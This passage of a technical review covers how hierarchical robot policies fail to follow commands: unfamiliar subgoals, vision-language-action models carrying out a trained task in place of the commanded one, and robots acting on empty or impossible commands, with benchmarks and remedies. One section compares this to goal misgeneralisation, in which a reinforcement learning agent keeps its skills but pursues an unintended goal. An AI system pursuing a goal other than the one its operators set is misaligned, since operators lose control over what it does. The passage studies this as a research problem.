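Shi and Li first attributed the drop to the landmarks' unfamiliar distance. They then retrained a worker with landmarks among its targets, but it still succeeded only 86.0% of the time, against 89.7% for the same type of worker with nearby waypoints, so unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation. The loss was concentrated in one task, where success fell by 24.7 points. Shi and Li suggest that the worker depends on receiving a fresh target at each step, and that a distant landmark acts like a target that has stopped updating. When they held each waypoint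 fixed for 25 steps, success fell to zero.

Another possible reason is that workers learn poorly from distant goals. In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) trained workers on goals at various ranges, then gave them all oracle subgoals at the same fixed distances. As the training goals became more distant, workers trained by imitation became much worse at reaching nearby subgoals, while those trained by reinforcement learning declined less.

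The explanation is that a distant goal narrows down the next action less than a nearby one. If a robot has to move three objects, up to six orders can lead to the same final arrangement, so a picture of that arrangement doesn't show which object to pick up first. Zhou and colleagues express this as

I(A_t; S_{t+k′} | S_t) ≤ I(A_t; S_{t+k} | S_t) for k′ > k.

Here A_t is the action at time t, S_t is the state, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much the future state reveals about the action given the current state. The result holds if the recorded behaviour depends only on the current state.

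The trained networks' actions depended more on the current state and less on the goal, even when the goal was close. Mixing in random goals from the dataset had a similar effect and reduced success for every algorithm tested. Adding goals to the training distribution can therefore make a worker less responsive to all of them. Shi and Li's retrained worker also learned by imitation, so this effect may explain some of its loss.

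This problem is partly avoidable. Zhou and colleagues trained a long-range worker to match both a short-range worker's actions and its sensitivity to changes in the state. On a simulated task with three cubes, this raised the success rate from 4% to 30%.

Shi and Li instead kept the landmarks for choosing a route but gave the worker closer targets. Their program searches each stretch between landmarks for more narrow places and repeats the search until it finds no more. It can then fill the remaining gaps with points from the successful recordings, spaced about one unit of maze distance apart.

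On a humanoid maze task with two routes around an obstacle, adding closer, intermediate landmarks raised success from 70.0% to 96.0% and reduced stalls by 64%. On another task, they made no significant difference (83.2% without them and 81.6% with them). Both versions also used a map of the maze to look a few cells ahead, so the comparison doesn't isolate unfamiliar distance as the cause of the stalls.

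In a further test without the map, recorded points filled the gaps, and the robot succeeded 96.7% of the time on the two-route task. With dense waypoints but no landmarks, it succeeded only 29.3% of the time. Targets had to lead along a workable route as well as being close and familiar.

### What Theorem T6 guarantees

Shi and Li also prove a bound on the worker's error, which they call Theorem T6. Let δ(s, w) be the expected distance between the subgoal w and the state the worker reaches after acting from state s. Let ν be the distribution of subgoals that the planner sends from s, and μ the distribution of training subgoals that lie ahead along the planned route. Then

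E_{w∼ν}[δ(s, w)] ≤ ε + L · W₁(ν, μ).

The first term, ε, bounds the worker's average error for subgoals drawn from μ. The Wasserstein distance, W₁, is the smallest average distance the training subgoals would have to move for their distribution to match the planner's. L limits how quickly the error can change as the subgoal moves. For example, if ε = 0.1, L = 2 and W₁ = 0.5, the average error is at most 1.1.

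The theorem rests on three assumptions:

- From every state, the worker's average error on training subgoals along the route is at most ε. A good average over all states is not enough.
- Moving a subgoal by one unit changes the error by at most L.
- The recordings contain suitable subgoals ahead of every state from which the planner has a route.

When the two distributions match, W₁ is zero and the average error is at most ε. The worker will then do about as well as it does on familiar subgoals, which is reassuring only if it does well on those.

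When the distributions differ, the bound depends on the second assumption. The smoothness of the policy network limits L within the training data, but Shi and Li note that the error can be arbitrarily large outside it. In the corridor, recordings that end at 2 m can't provide a value of L for goals between 2 m and 6 m, and without a valid L there is no bound. Even a large bound wouldn't prove that the worker will fail, since the linear worker reaches 6 m when there is no wall. Shi and Li take ε and L as given without measuring them, so the theorem can't predict a success rate.

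They measured W₁ for their own waypoints, each of which specifies the robot's full state, including its posture and speed. Velocity accounted for 98.1% of the squared distance from the training distribution and horizontal position for only 0.4%, so position is only part of what makes a state unfamiliar. In a related comparison, Shi and Li varied how the planner built each waypoint.

| State sent as the waypoint | Success |
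|---|---|
| A recorded state near the route, moving in the right direction | 90% |
| The same kind of state, with its position replaced by the exact route point | 77% |
| The robot's current posture, placed at the route point | 67% |
| An arbitrary recorded state from near the route point | 62% |

The order fits the theorem, although Shi and Li estimated how far each kind of waypoint was from the training data by reasoning and did not measure the distance for all four. A waypoint at the end of the route that showed the robot standing still made it stall. They explain that the worker acts as if it has already arrived when given a subgoal with zero velocity.

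A single missing state can cause failure. In an experiment in *Dueling World Models* (2026), each recorded episode in a four-room grid ended when the agent touched the goal, so the goal never appeared as a starting state in 200,000 transitions. The network that encoded the agent's position placed the goal 10.5 cells from its true location, compared with an error of about 0.005 cells elsewhere. A controller that searched for actions ending at the goal never succeeded. Letting the agent walk through the goal during data collection raised success to 100%. The usual measures of prediction accuracy were the same in both cases, so they did not reveal the problem.

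### Training for goals outside the data

One early response was to train the worker's value function to give unfamiliar goals low values. *Hierarchical Planning Through Goal-Conditioned Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced perturbed goal sampling for this purpose. During training, the program sometimes encodes a goal image as a short vector, adds noise and decodes the result. No recorded trajectory reaches this altered goal, so its reward is always negative, and the value function learns to give such goals low values. The planner uses the same value function in its search, so it tends to avoid them.

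Perturbing the goals changes which ones the planner chooses but doesn't teach the worker to reach new ones. It can also penalise an altered goal that is achievable, because the program treats every goal missing from the recordings as a miss. In a driving simulator, the version with perturbed goals scored higher in seven of eight settings, by 0.5 to 6.3 points on a scale where 100 matches an expert, but every gap was smaller than the standard deviation across the five runs, so the evidence of a benefit is weak.

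A year later, Yang and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to make the worker succeed on unseen goals. They built 26 simulated tasks for a robot arm or hand, 17 of which used starting positions or goals outside the training data. For example, a worker might train on the right side of a table and then have to push a box to the left side. The table gives average success over 200 goals per task.

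| Method | Familiar goals | Unseen goals |
|---|---|---|
| GOAT, weighted imitation with extra weight on uncertain pairs | 91.2% | 70.9% |
| WGCSL, weighted imitation | 88.1% | 62.1% |
| CQL+HER, pessimistic value-based learning | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| GCSL, imitation with hindsight relabelling | 62.3% | 28.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 59.5% | 21.7% |
| DDPG+HER, value-based learning without pessimism | 44.6% | 23.7% |

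Yang and colleagues' method, GOAT, still imitates recorded actions, but it gives more weight to those that made progress towards the goal and discards the worst ones. It also gives more weight to state-goal pairs for which several value functions give different estimates, since these pairs tend to be rare in the data. Weighting by progress contributed most, raising success on unseen goals from 28.8% to 53.1%. The extra weight on pairs with differing estimates added 4.5 points.

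Yang and colleagues conclude that pessimism limits generalisation. Their two-dimensional experiment supports this, but the results on robot tasks are less clear. CQL+HER kept about 68% of its success rate when the goals were unseen, and WGCSL kept about 70%. Most of the difference between their success rates on unseen goals was already present on familiar goals.

Results also varied greatly between tasks. After training to reach points on the right, GOAT reached 99.9% of points on the left, but after training to slide an object to nearby targets, it hit only 25.1% of distant ones.

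*Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) addresses one kind of unfamiliar goal, the kind that requires stitching, like getting from A to F in the earlier maze. It draws training goals from everywhere the data-collecting policies could reach in combination, not only from where each one went alone.

*Bilinear Flow Policy* reports tests in which the goal object, a plate, was placed in new positions. Failures became more common as the plate moved further from the training area, but the new policy succeeded more often than FLOW and at greater distances. Workers therefore differ in how far outside their training data they can be trusted, so a single distance limit would not suit them all.

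## Robot policies that carry out a trained task instead of the commanded one

In the corridor, silent substitution meant stopping at a familiar position, but workers that take instructions in words can substitute whole tasks. A VLA policy may complete a different task when its command is easy to carry out but was rarely or never paired with the scene in training.

### "Grasp the screw"

*Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (Chen, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) includes a log of this failure in a two-level system. The task was to put a screw on a plate, and a mushroom and a corn cob were also on the table. The planner, Google's Gemini 3.0, looked at a new camera image every 20 steps and issued a subtask in words. It commanded "grasp the screw", but the low-level policy picked up the corn. The planner detected the corn in the next image,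 told the policy to release it and repeated the command. The policy picked up the corn again, then picked up the mushroom on the next two attempts.

The planner identified the error correctly every time, but in this test it could only issue subtasks, and the worker's training data contained no object called a screw. Later runs with other commands showed that the arm could pick up a screw.

Chen and colleagues address this problem by training the low-level policy on several styles of command, so that the planner has another way to express a command. Coordinates in the commands are pixel positions in the camera image.

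| Style | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Put the carrot in the pot |
| Subtask | Reach for the carrot |
| Motion | Move left |
| Gripper trace | Move from [x₁, y₁] to [x₂, y₂] |
| Point | Pick up the object at [x, y] |
| Combination | Move left from [x₁, y₁] to the carrot at [x₂, y₂] |

The new commands describe existing recordings, so they require no new robot data. Vision models locate the objects and the gripper in each recording, and an earlier version of Gemini divides the recording into subtasks and writes commands for each one in the different styles. This turned about 38,000 task labels into nearly 2 million commands. During training, a randomly chosen command replaces the original label. The worker learns to grasp whatever is at a given point, so the planner can point at the screw without naming it.

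To find out how much the low-level policy could do with good commands, Chen and colleagues first had a person act as the planner. The person completed nearly 100% of the tasks when free to choose among command styles, and did better with any single style than with task labels. Motions were the best single style overall, but points and traces worked best for objects whose names were not in the policy's training data.

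Gemini was then the planner on a set of longer tasks, using every command style except gripper traces. The robot completed 84% of the steps on average, compared with 64% when Gemini could issue only subtasks and 48% for OpenVLA, an ordinary VLA policy without a planner. On the screw task, it completed 80% of the steps, compared with 30% with subtasks alone. In a separate test, the robot completed 84.6% of tasks with a smaller planner trained to issue these commands, compared with 50.5% with OpenVLA.

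The gains from the extra styles varied, and progress on stacking pots on a towel rose only from 60% to 65%. The planner still has to determine which style will succeed, and the worker sometimes undoes progress by picking up an object it has just put down. Even when commanded to "move left", the worker tends to move towards something on the left that it could pick up, which may be the wrong object if there are several.

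*π0.7* (2026) describes a later robot model that extends the use of varied commands by training on detailed language, generated subgoal images and notes on how well each recorded episode went. But a more precise command helps only if it affects the low-level policy's actions. *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions* (2026) reports a two-level system in which the planner's waypoints had almost no influence on the movement because the image and the instruction outweighed them.

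### Why the image can outweigh the instruction

Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, use Bayes' rule to explain how a worker can receive an instruction and still act on the scene alone:

P(a | o, l) ∝ P(a | o) · P(l | a, o).

Here o is the robot's observation of the scene, l is the instruction and a is the action. P(a | o) is the probability of the action given only the scene. P(l | a, o) measures how well the instruction fits that action in that scene.

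Suppose a worker has nearly always picked up the bowl in a scene, so P(a | o) is 0.95 for reaching towards the bowl and 0.05 for reaching towards a bottle. The planner's instruction is to pick up the bottle. If the worker has learned the language well, P(l | a, o) might be 0.01 for the bowl and 0.9 for the bottle. The products are 0.0095 and 0.045, so the worker reaches for the bottle about 83% of the time. If the worker barely distinguishes the two actions given the instruction, with values of 0.4 and 0.6, the products are 0.38 and 0.03. It then reaches for the bowl about 93% of the time, even though the instruction was correct.

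Robot datasets give the worker little reason to learn the distinction. Operators often repeat one task many times in the same scene, so the image already reveals which task comes next. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, express this as a limit on what the instruction can add:

I(l; a | o) ≤ H(l | o).

The left side is the information that the instruction and the action share once the scene is known. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction given only the scene. This uncertainty is 1 bit if two tasks are equally common in a scene, about 0.08 bits if one of them accounts for 99% of the recordings, and zero if there is only one task.

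*APT* (2026) shows that the best policy that never receives an instruction has a loss at most H(l | o) higher than the best policy that does. When the scene predicts the task, this gap is small, so ignoring language barely raises the training loss. *APT* argues that training is biased towards the vision-only solution because it is simpler, although the bound doesn't prove that a network will ignore language.

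Lian and colleagues tested how well a worker could perform using that solution. They trained one version of a VLA policy normally and another on images alone, then compared their success on RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, and on the four parts of LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark.

| Test | Trained with instructions | Trained without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
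| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

LIBERO Goal is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. A policy that receives no instruction can only guess among them, and it scores 9.8%, about what random guessing would achieve. On the other tests, a high score is weak evidence that a policy follows instructions.

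The version trained on images alone is a different network, so its results don't prove that the normally trained one ignores language. Fang and colleagues provide more direct evidence. When they removed the instruction, π0.5 trained in the usual way still completed 51.7% of LIBERO tasks.

Lian and colleagues try to make the instruction matter by adding a term to the training objective, based on

log π(a | o, l) − log p(a | o).

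This difference is large when the instruction makes the recorded action much more probable than the scene alone does. The network estimates it indirectly, from how much its internal summary of the action helps predict the instruction. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. With a real arm picking up a block of an unseen colour, it rose from 2 out of 30 to 9 out of 30. Lian and colleagues also recommend recording several tasks in each scene, which they regard as the more fundamental solution.

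### Counting the trained task as well as the commanded one

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to measure substitution directly. It pairs LIBERO's scene layouts with new instructions that the robot could carry out there. Its 50 tasks fall into four groups, according to what they ask for: objects that were only background during training, a different target object, a longer sequence with new targets, or an object that the worker's LIBERO training did not include. Each worker attempts every task 50 times.

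The scoring covers both the commanded task and the task the worker originally learned in that scene. For each, it records whether the gripper touched the right object and whether the robot completed the task. The table gives averages over the four groups.

| Worker | Touched commanded object | Completed commanded task | Touched trained object | Completed trained task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 0.4% | 83.6% | 78.6% |
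| π0 | 28.8% | 9.6% | 63.0% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 30.8% | 13.2% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 37.3% | 13.8% | 56.1% | 39.3% |

All four policies completed the trained task far more often than the commanded one. OpenVLA-OFT behaved almost as if the instruction had not changed. π0.5 responded to the new instructions, but it completed the commanded task most often when the target had been a background object in the LIBERO training data (24.4%) and much less often when the target was absent from that data (6.9%).

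Fang and colleagues then removed the trained task's object from the scenes in the background-object group and gave the same commands. Averaged over OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, success rose from 20% to 40%, and the share of trials in which the gripper touched the commanded object rose from 39.0% to 64.4%. For π0.5 alone, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The policies could therefore do many of these tasks but often went for the familiar object when it was present. Having less clutter in the scene may also have helped a little. Substitution explains only some of the failures, since 60% of attempts still failed without the trained object.

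An ordinary success rate does not distinguish these substitutions from other failures. For π0.5, it would be 13.2%, with the other 86.8% of trials counted as failures. If no trial completed both tasks, about 70% of those failures were successful executions of the wrong task. An engineer who saw only the failure rate might collect more demonstrations of grasping, although the grasping often worked. Detecting substitution requires checking the goal condition of every task the policy has learned in that scene, not just the commanded one.

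The same pattern appeared on a real arm. Fang and colleagues placed three identical cups in a row and trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of picking up the middle cup, but only one each for the left and right cups. They then asked for the left or right cup in 20 trials. The robot went to the middle cup in 15 trials and picked it up every time. It went to the correct cup in the other five and picked it up in four. Because the robot picked up a cup in 19 of the 20 trials, its low success rate of 4 out of 20 came almost entirely from choosing the wrong cup.

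Sometimes the robot completes the commanded task and then continues with the trained one. In another test, the trained task was to put an apple on a tray and then a banana. When π0.5 was told to put only the apple there, it often added the banana too. A program that stopped checking once the apple was on the tray would record a success. *RoboFollow* (2026), a later benchmark, scores the robot's apparent intent separately from its execution, which helps to distinguish a robot that chose the wrong object from one that mishandled the right one.

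### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues also propose a correction that works while the robot is running, called counterfactual action guidance. The system predicts an action chunk twice from the same image, once with the instruction and once without it. It then exaggerates the difference:

a = a_uncond + ω(a_cond − a_uncond),

where a_cond is the prediction with the instruction, a_uncond is the prediction without it, and ω sets the strength of the guidance. With ω = 1, the formula returns the worker's usual action.

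For example, suppose the trained object is on the left and the commanded object is on the right. Without an instruction, the worker would move its gripper 4 cm to the left, or −4. With the instruction, it would move only 1 cm to the left, or −1. The instruction shifts the movement 3 cm to the right, but the gripper still moves left. With ω = 1.5, the movement becomes −4 + 1.5 × 3 = 0.5, or slightly to the right. With ω = 3, the gripper moves 5 cm to the right, which might overshoot. If the worker would move 4 cm to the left with or without the instruction, the difference is zero and no value of ω changes the movement.

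The simplest version uses the same network for both predictions and omits the instruction for one of them. Another version uses a separate network trained only on images and actions, which gives a cleaner estimate of what the policy would do without an instruction. Fang and colleagues set ω to 1.5 for π0.5 and to 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which depends more on the image.

| Worker | Guidance | Completed commanded task | Completed trained task |
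|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| π0.5 | Same network | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| π0.5 | Separate network | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | None | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Same network | 0.9% | 76.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Separate network | 2.1% | 41.0% |

Even with the better version, π0.5 completed the trained task more often than the commanded one. Guidance also prevented many more substitutions than it turned into successes. For OpenVLA-OFT, the separate network reduced completions of the trained task by 37.6 percentage points but raised completions of the commanded task by only 1.7. Failing at both tasks may be safer than completing the wrong one, but the robot still hasn't carried out the planner's command.

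Guidance can't supply a missing skill either. In the test with three cups, π0.5 never picked up the left or right cup when it had no demonstrations of either, even with guidance. With one demonstration of each, guidance raised success from 4 to 7 out of 20, and with two, from 6 to 13. The second prediction increased the time needed for each action chunk from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) retested the same-network version on three of LIBERO-CF's four groups and found a similar gain for π0.5, from 12.3% to 17.9%. However, guidance reduced success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. Fang and colleagues reported no such loss on their real robot, but they used the separate network there. An engineer who wants to use the same-network version should therefore also test it on tasks the worker already does well.

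### When the instruction recalls the wrong place

Guidance relies on the instruction moving the worker in the right direction. Zhang and colleagues show that the instruction sometimes moves it towards where the named object was in training. In one experiment, they kept a familiar scene but asked for a different object in it, which had been somewhere else in its own training task. A worker that follows the scene should go to the location used in the scene's original task. A worker that has memorised a location for each instruction should go to the requested object's old location, and one that finds the object in the image should go to its current location.

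OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA followed the scene rather than the instruction. π0 and π0-FAST went to the requested object's old position, as π0.5 usually did, so the instruction did affect this second group's movement. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* supports this. In its runs with π0.5, 52% repeated the scene's original task, but another 15% carried out a different trained task, apparently triggered by the new wording.

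The worker still uses vision to guide its movements. When the experimenters swapped two objects and then shifted them slightly, the worker accurately followed the wrong object to its shifted position in all nine such runs, which shows that it was not replaying recorded coordinates.

Guidance can therefore make performance worse. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, π0.5 reached a relocated can of alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and in only 5 with it. Most of the other attempts ended at the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training. By increasing the influence of the word "soup", guidance had also strengthened the word's association with that place.

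To separate the helpful and harmful effects of the instruction, Zhang and colleagues blocked, one at a time, the two routes by which it can affect π0.5's action. One route goes through the network's representation of the image, where the instruction helps to locate the named object, and the other goes directly to the action. With both routes open, π0.5 reached the relocated object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed that this route was a problem.

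Their alternative form of guidance strengthens the route through the image and suppresses the direct one. On a test with relocated objects, it raised π0.5's success from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. On the LIBERO-CF groups, it reached 18.2% success, about the same as counterfactual action guidance. The method depends on the worker locating the named object in the image. It made no improvement for a bottle of barbecue sauce, which π0.5 did not locate reliably.

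Changing the training data can remove the ambiguity. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* proposes training on demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in visibly different scenes, so that a policy can't fit the data by memorising one movement per instruction. On a real robot arm, one worker trained on 400 demonstrations in a single layout, and another trained on 400 demonstrations spread over four layouts. The second worker's training updates combined matched demonstrations from different layouts. With objects in new positions, the first worker succeeded in 3 of 40 trials and the second in 35.

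The improvement was smaller when the instruction changed. In simulation, average success rose from 36% to 59% when object positions were swapped, but only from 21% to 28% when the robot was asked to do a new task. In one set of tasks, the training data gave different destinations for a bowl, but every instruction mentioned a bowl. After training, the robot wrongly completed the original placement in 3 of 30 trials with a new destination, down from 29. But when the command named a different object, the robot still picked up the bowl. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) trains the network to suppress visual features that identify the task, to try to avoid collecting examples of every such distinction.

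### Similarity to goal misgeneralisation

These failures resemble goal misgeneralisation, in which a reinforcement learning agent remains capable in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) traces it to features that predict reward during training but not afterwards. One agent that had learned to open boxes with keys kept collecting keys when most of them were no longer useful. In both kinds of failure, training doesn't separate the intended behaviour from a simpler one, and greater skill can make the wrong behaviour more effective. The main difference is that a VLA policy receives its goal as a command, while the reinforcement learning agent has to learn its goal from rewards. The formal definition in *CoinRun* (2023) also requires the agent to act as if it were maximising some other reward, both in training and in the new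 conditions. A robot that picks up the middle cup may only be copying a familiar movement, so this error alone doesn't show that it has learned a different objective.

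## What robot policies do with commands that cannot be carried out

The tests of silent substitution used commands the robot could have carried out, but a planner can also send commands that no policy could carry out. If it mistakes a jar for a bottle, it may name an object that isn't in the scene. It may also specify a task the arm can't do, such as painting a cabinet. A connection fault can drop or scramble a message, leaving the policy with an empty string or a jumble of letters. In each case the robot should normally hold still, but an ordinary VLA policy has no output for refusal.

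*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) tested commands that could not be carried out on policies trained on the LIBERO benchmark. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and place it in a basket. When the researchers removed the bottle but kept the command, the gripper still closed on the bottle's usual spot. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they changed the command to "xxx" or a random string of letters, the arm followed almost the same path to the dressing as before.

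These are individual observations, without rates. The last one is less surprising than it looks, because each scene in that part of LIBERO has only one task. A stricter test would need a scene with several possible tasks.

### Starting without a command

Jang and colleagues ran that test in the simulated kitchen of LIBERO Goal, where ten tasks share one layout. For each of 200 starting states, 20 from each task, they kept the object positions and random seeds fixed and changed only the text of the command. The six policies were π0.5, SmolVLA, Evo-1, Fast-WAM (which also predicts future video) and two versions of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, one official and one that the researchers fine-tuned.

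A program checked the goal conditions of all ten tasks after every step and sorted each run into one of four outcomes:

- **Completion:** the robot completed one of the ten tasks within 300 steps.
- **Attempt:** the gripper touched an object or fixture, but the robot completed nothing.
- **Motion without contact:** the robot touched nothing, but its hand moved 5 cm or more.
- **Non-start:** the robot touched nothing, and its hand moved less than 5 cm.

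When a command is empty or meaningless, the robot's only correct response is not to start. The table's first column of numbers gives success at the commanded task. The other columns give the share of runs in which the robot completed any of the ten tasks, although the command named none of them.

| Policy | Valid command | Empty | "do something" | "xxx" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 94.0% | 90.0% | 86.5% |
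| GR00T, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 63.0% | 60.5% | 63.0% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 56.5% | 68.0% | 64.5% |
| GR00T, official | 96.0% | 43.5% | 51.5% | 49.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 30.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The robot started to act in all of these runs. With an empty command, five of the six policies completed a task in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs, and π0.5 completed tasks almost as often without a command as with one.

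SmolVLA rarely completed a task, but it still moved the robot. With an empty command, its gripper touched the stove first in 198 of 200 runs. With "do something", the gripper touched nothing in 153 runs, but its furthest point was still a median of 42 cm from where it started. SmolVLA was also the weakest policy with valid commands, so its low completion rate may only reflect a lack of skill.

Without a command, each policy favoured one or two tasks. π0.5, Fast-WAM and Evo-1 most often put the bowl on the plate. The official GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet, and the fine-tuned one most often put the wine bottle on its rack or turned on the stove. All six started from the same states, so the preference must come from the policy and its training. It is only a tendency, though, because when Jang and colleagues repeated GR00T runs from the same state with a different random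 seed, the outcome matched 47% to 65% of the time.

As with substitution, an ordinary success rate does not show this behaviour, because it counts only the task designated for each starting state. Given an empty command, the fine-tuned GR00T completed the designated task in only 6.5% of runs but completed some task in 63.0%.

### The command selects the task but not the start

To find out what the command does control, Jang and colleagues gave the two GR00T policies the command for a different task in the same scene. The fine-tuned version completed the new task in 92.0% of runs and the official version in 96.0%, about as often as they completed the original task. With an empty command, they had completed the new task from the same states in 3.0% and 5.0% of runs, respectively. The text therefore strongly affected which task the robot did.

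This seems to conflict with the LIBERO-CF results, where policies mostly completed the trained task regardless of the command. The results probably differ because the GR00T policies were trained on ten tasks in one scene and needed the text to tell the tasks apart.

The researchers then used six commands that named objects in the scene but asked for impossible actions, such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither GR00T version held still in any of the 400 runs. The fine-tuned version completed an uncommanded task in 61.0% of its runs and the official version in 73.0%. The fine-tuned version behaved much the same way when commands named absent objects, such as "open the refrigerator door". It never held still and completed a task in 63.5% of runs.

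One way to express the finding is to split the probability that the robot sets out to do task k, from state s and with command g, into two factors:

P(k | s, g) = P(start | s, g) · P(k | start, s, g).

In these tests, the first factor was 1 for every command, whether valid, impossible, meaningless or empty. The command changed only the second factor. For a policy to be able to decline, its first factor would need to fall towards zero when nothing in the scene matches the command.

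The official GR00T also completed more tasks after an impossible command (73.0%) than after an empty one (43.5%). The text can therefore affect how often the robot completes a task, perhaps because naming a real object steers the arm towards it.

The evidence that the command selects the task comes from two policies with the same architecture in one simulated kitchen. The evidence that policies start without a command is broader, covering five model families.

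### Three attempts to make the robot wait

The simplest safeguard is an interlock that blocks all movement while the command is empty. Jang and colleagues calculated its effect from runs they had already recorded. For π0.5, it would have prevented 188 unwanted completions in 200 runs with an empty command, but allowed 180 with "do something" and 173 with "xxx". It would also allow every sentence a planner sends, even a mistaken one. The researchers therefore tested three other remedies.

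Jang and colleagues first tried putting "if no task is given do not move" in front of every command. None of the six policies ever stayed still as a result, and three completed more unwanted tasks than before. The added words also lowered success rates on valid commands, most severely for SmolVLA, which fell from 75.5% to 1.0%. The policies responded to the extra words as part of a task description. Jang and colleagues tried only one wording, so another might do less harm.

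The second remedy was a gate that compares the policy's first actions with those it would take without a command. From the same image and random seed, the policy generates one chunk of actions for the command g and another for an empty string, ∅. The gate then calculates

d = (1/H) Σ_h ‖(a_h(g) − a_h(∅)) / σ‖,

where H is the number of steps in the chunk, a_h is the action at step h, and σ scales each dimension of the action by its usual spread. If d is above a threshold τ, the robot proceeds. Otherwise the arm holds still for the whole run.

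These policies sample their actions with some randomness, so the same command can produce different chunks. The researchers gave each policy the same valid command ten times from the same state, repeated this for 50 states, and measured the distance between every pair of chunks. They set τ at the 95th percentile of those distances, which was 1.18 for the fine-tuned GR00T. The median d was 0.23 for "do something", 0.18 for "xxx" and 2.67 for valid commands, so the gate could easily separate the valid commands from the other two.

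The table compares success on valid commands with no remedy, with the prefix and with the gate. The last column gives the gate's range of non-start rates on empty, neutral and nonsense text.

| Policy | No remedy | Prefix | Gate | Held still by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 96.0% | 73.5% | 66.0–100% |
| GR00T, fine-tuned | 92.5% | 88.0% | 91.5% | 98.5–100% |
| Evo-1 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
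| GR00T, official | 96.0% | 94.5% | 97.0% | 99.0–100% |
| Fast-WAM | 95.5% | 82.0% | 95.5% | 96.0–100% |
| SmolVLA | 75.5% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 100% |

The gate worked for five of the six policies. With π0.5, it let through 34.0% of the "xxx" runs and blocked 22.0% of the valid ones. The blocked valid runs came mainly from three tasks, including the one π0.5 did most often without a command. Jang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the gate detects whether a command changes the first actions, not whether the command is valid. If π0.5 would move the bowl to the plate anyway, a command to do so changes very little, so the gate treats it as no command.

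If that explanation is right, the gate would be a poor defence against infeasible commands. Jang and colleagues ran it only with valid, empty, neutral and nonsense text, so its effect on commands that involve absent objects or impossible actions is unknown. A command such as "pour the wine into the bowl" would probably send the arm towards the bottle, and that movement differs enough from the policy's default to pass the gate. The gate might stop other infeasible commands, but only if they left the first actions unchanged.

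The gate also has to be applied at the start of a run. On the first image, only 11.1% of the fine-tuned GR00T's pairs of action chunks for different valid commands were within τ of each other. By step 75, when the robot had already touched an object in most runs, 94.6% were, so applying the same check later would stop valid tasks too.

The third remedy was to teach the policy to wait. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned GR00T on 200 demonstrations, and 15% of the time they replaced the command with an empty string, a neutral sentence or random letters and set the target action to no movement. They trained three versions with different random seeds, and none completed a task in 1,800 runs with empty, neutral or nonsense text. The robot touched something in at most 2% of runs. Success on valid commands stayed between 91.5% and 95.0%.

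However, the arms did not reliably stay in place, because small outputs added up over 300 steps and often moved the hand past the 5 cm limit. Depending on the text, the non-start rate was 87.5–100% for the first version, 1.0–57.0% for the second and 25.0–81.0% for the third. An engineer could probably remove this drift by ignoring very small movements. All three versions failed more seriously when commands referred to absent objects. They started every time and completed some task in 66–70% of runs, compared with 63.5% without the extra training.

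The training data explains this result, because every example of waiting came with text that didn't describe a task. The policy could therefore learn to recognise such text without using the image. "Open the refrigerator door" reads like a normal command, and only the image shows that there is no refrigerator.

### Why a failed task is not a refusal

A robot that receives an infeasible command may hold still, or reach for the wrong object and drop it. Both count as failures in a success rate. Hou, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ConflictVLA-Bench*, call the second pattern failed persistence. It is a form of the confident failure described earlier.

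To separate the two, the researchers altered LIBERO commands to create 1,413 conflicts. Some commands contradict themselves, and others name an absent object, assume a false spatial relation or ask for something physically impossible. They used each command with and without a prompt to check the premise, which made 2,826 tasks. They then ran eight policies on every task from five starting states.

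Each run with a command that cannot be carried out is paired with a run in which the same policy starts from the same state with the original, valid command. When analysing failures, Hou and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the valid run succeeded. In these pairs the policy clearly had the skill, so the remaining question is whether it stopped attempting the task when given the invalid command.

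Their main measure is how far the gripper still approached the original target:

approach ratio = A_conflict / A_valid,

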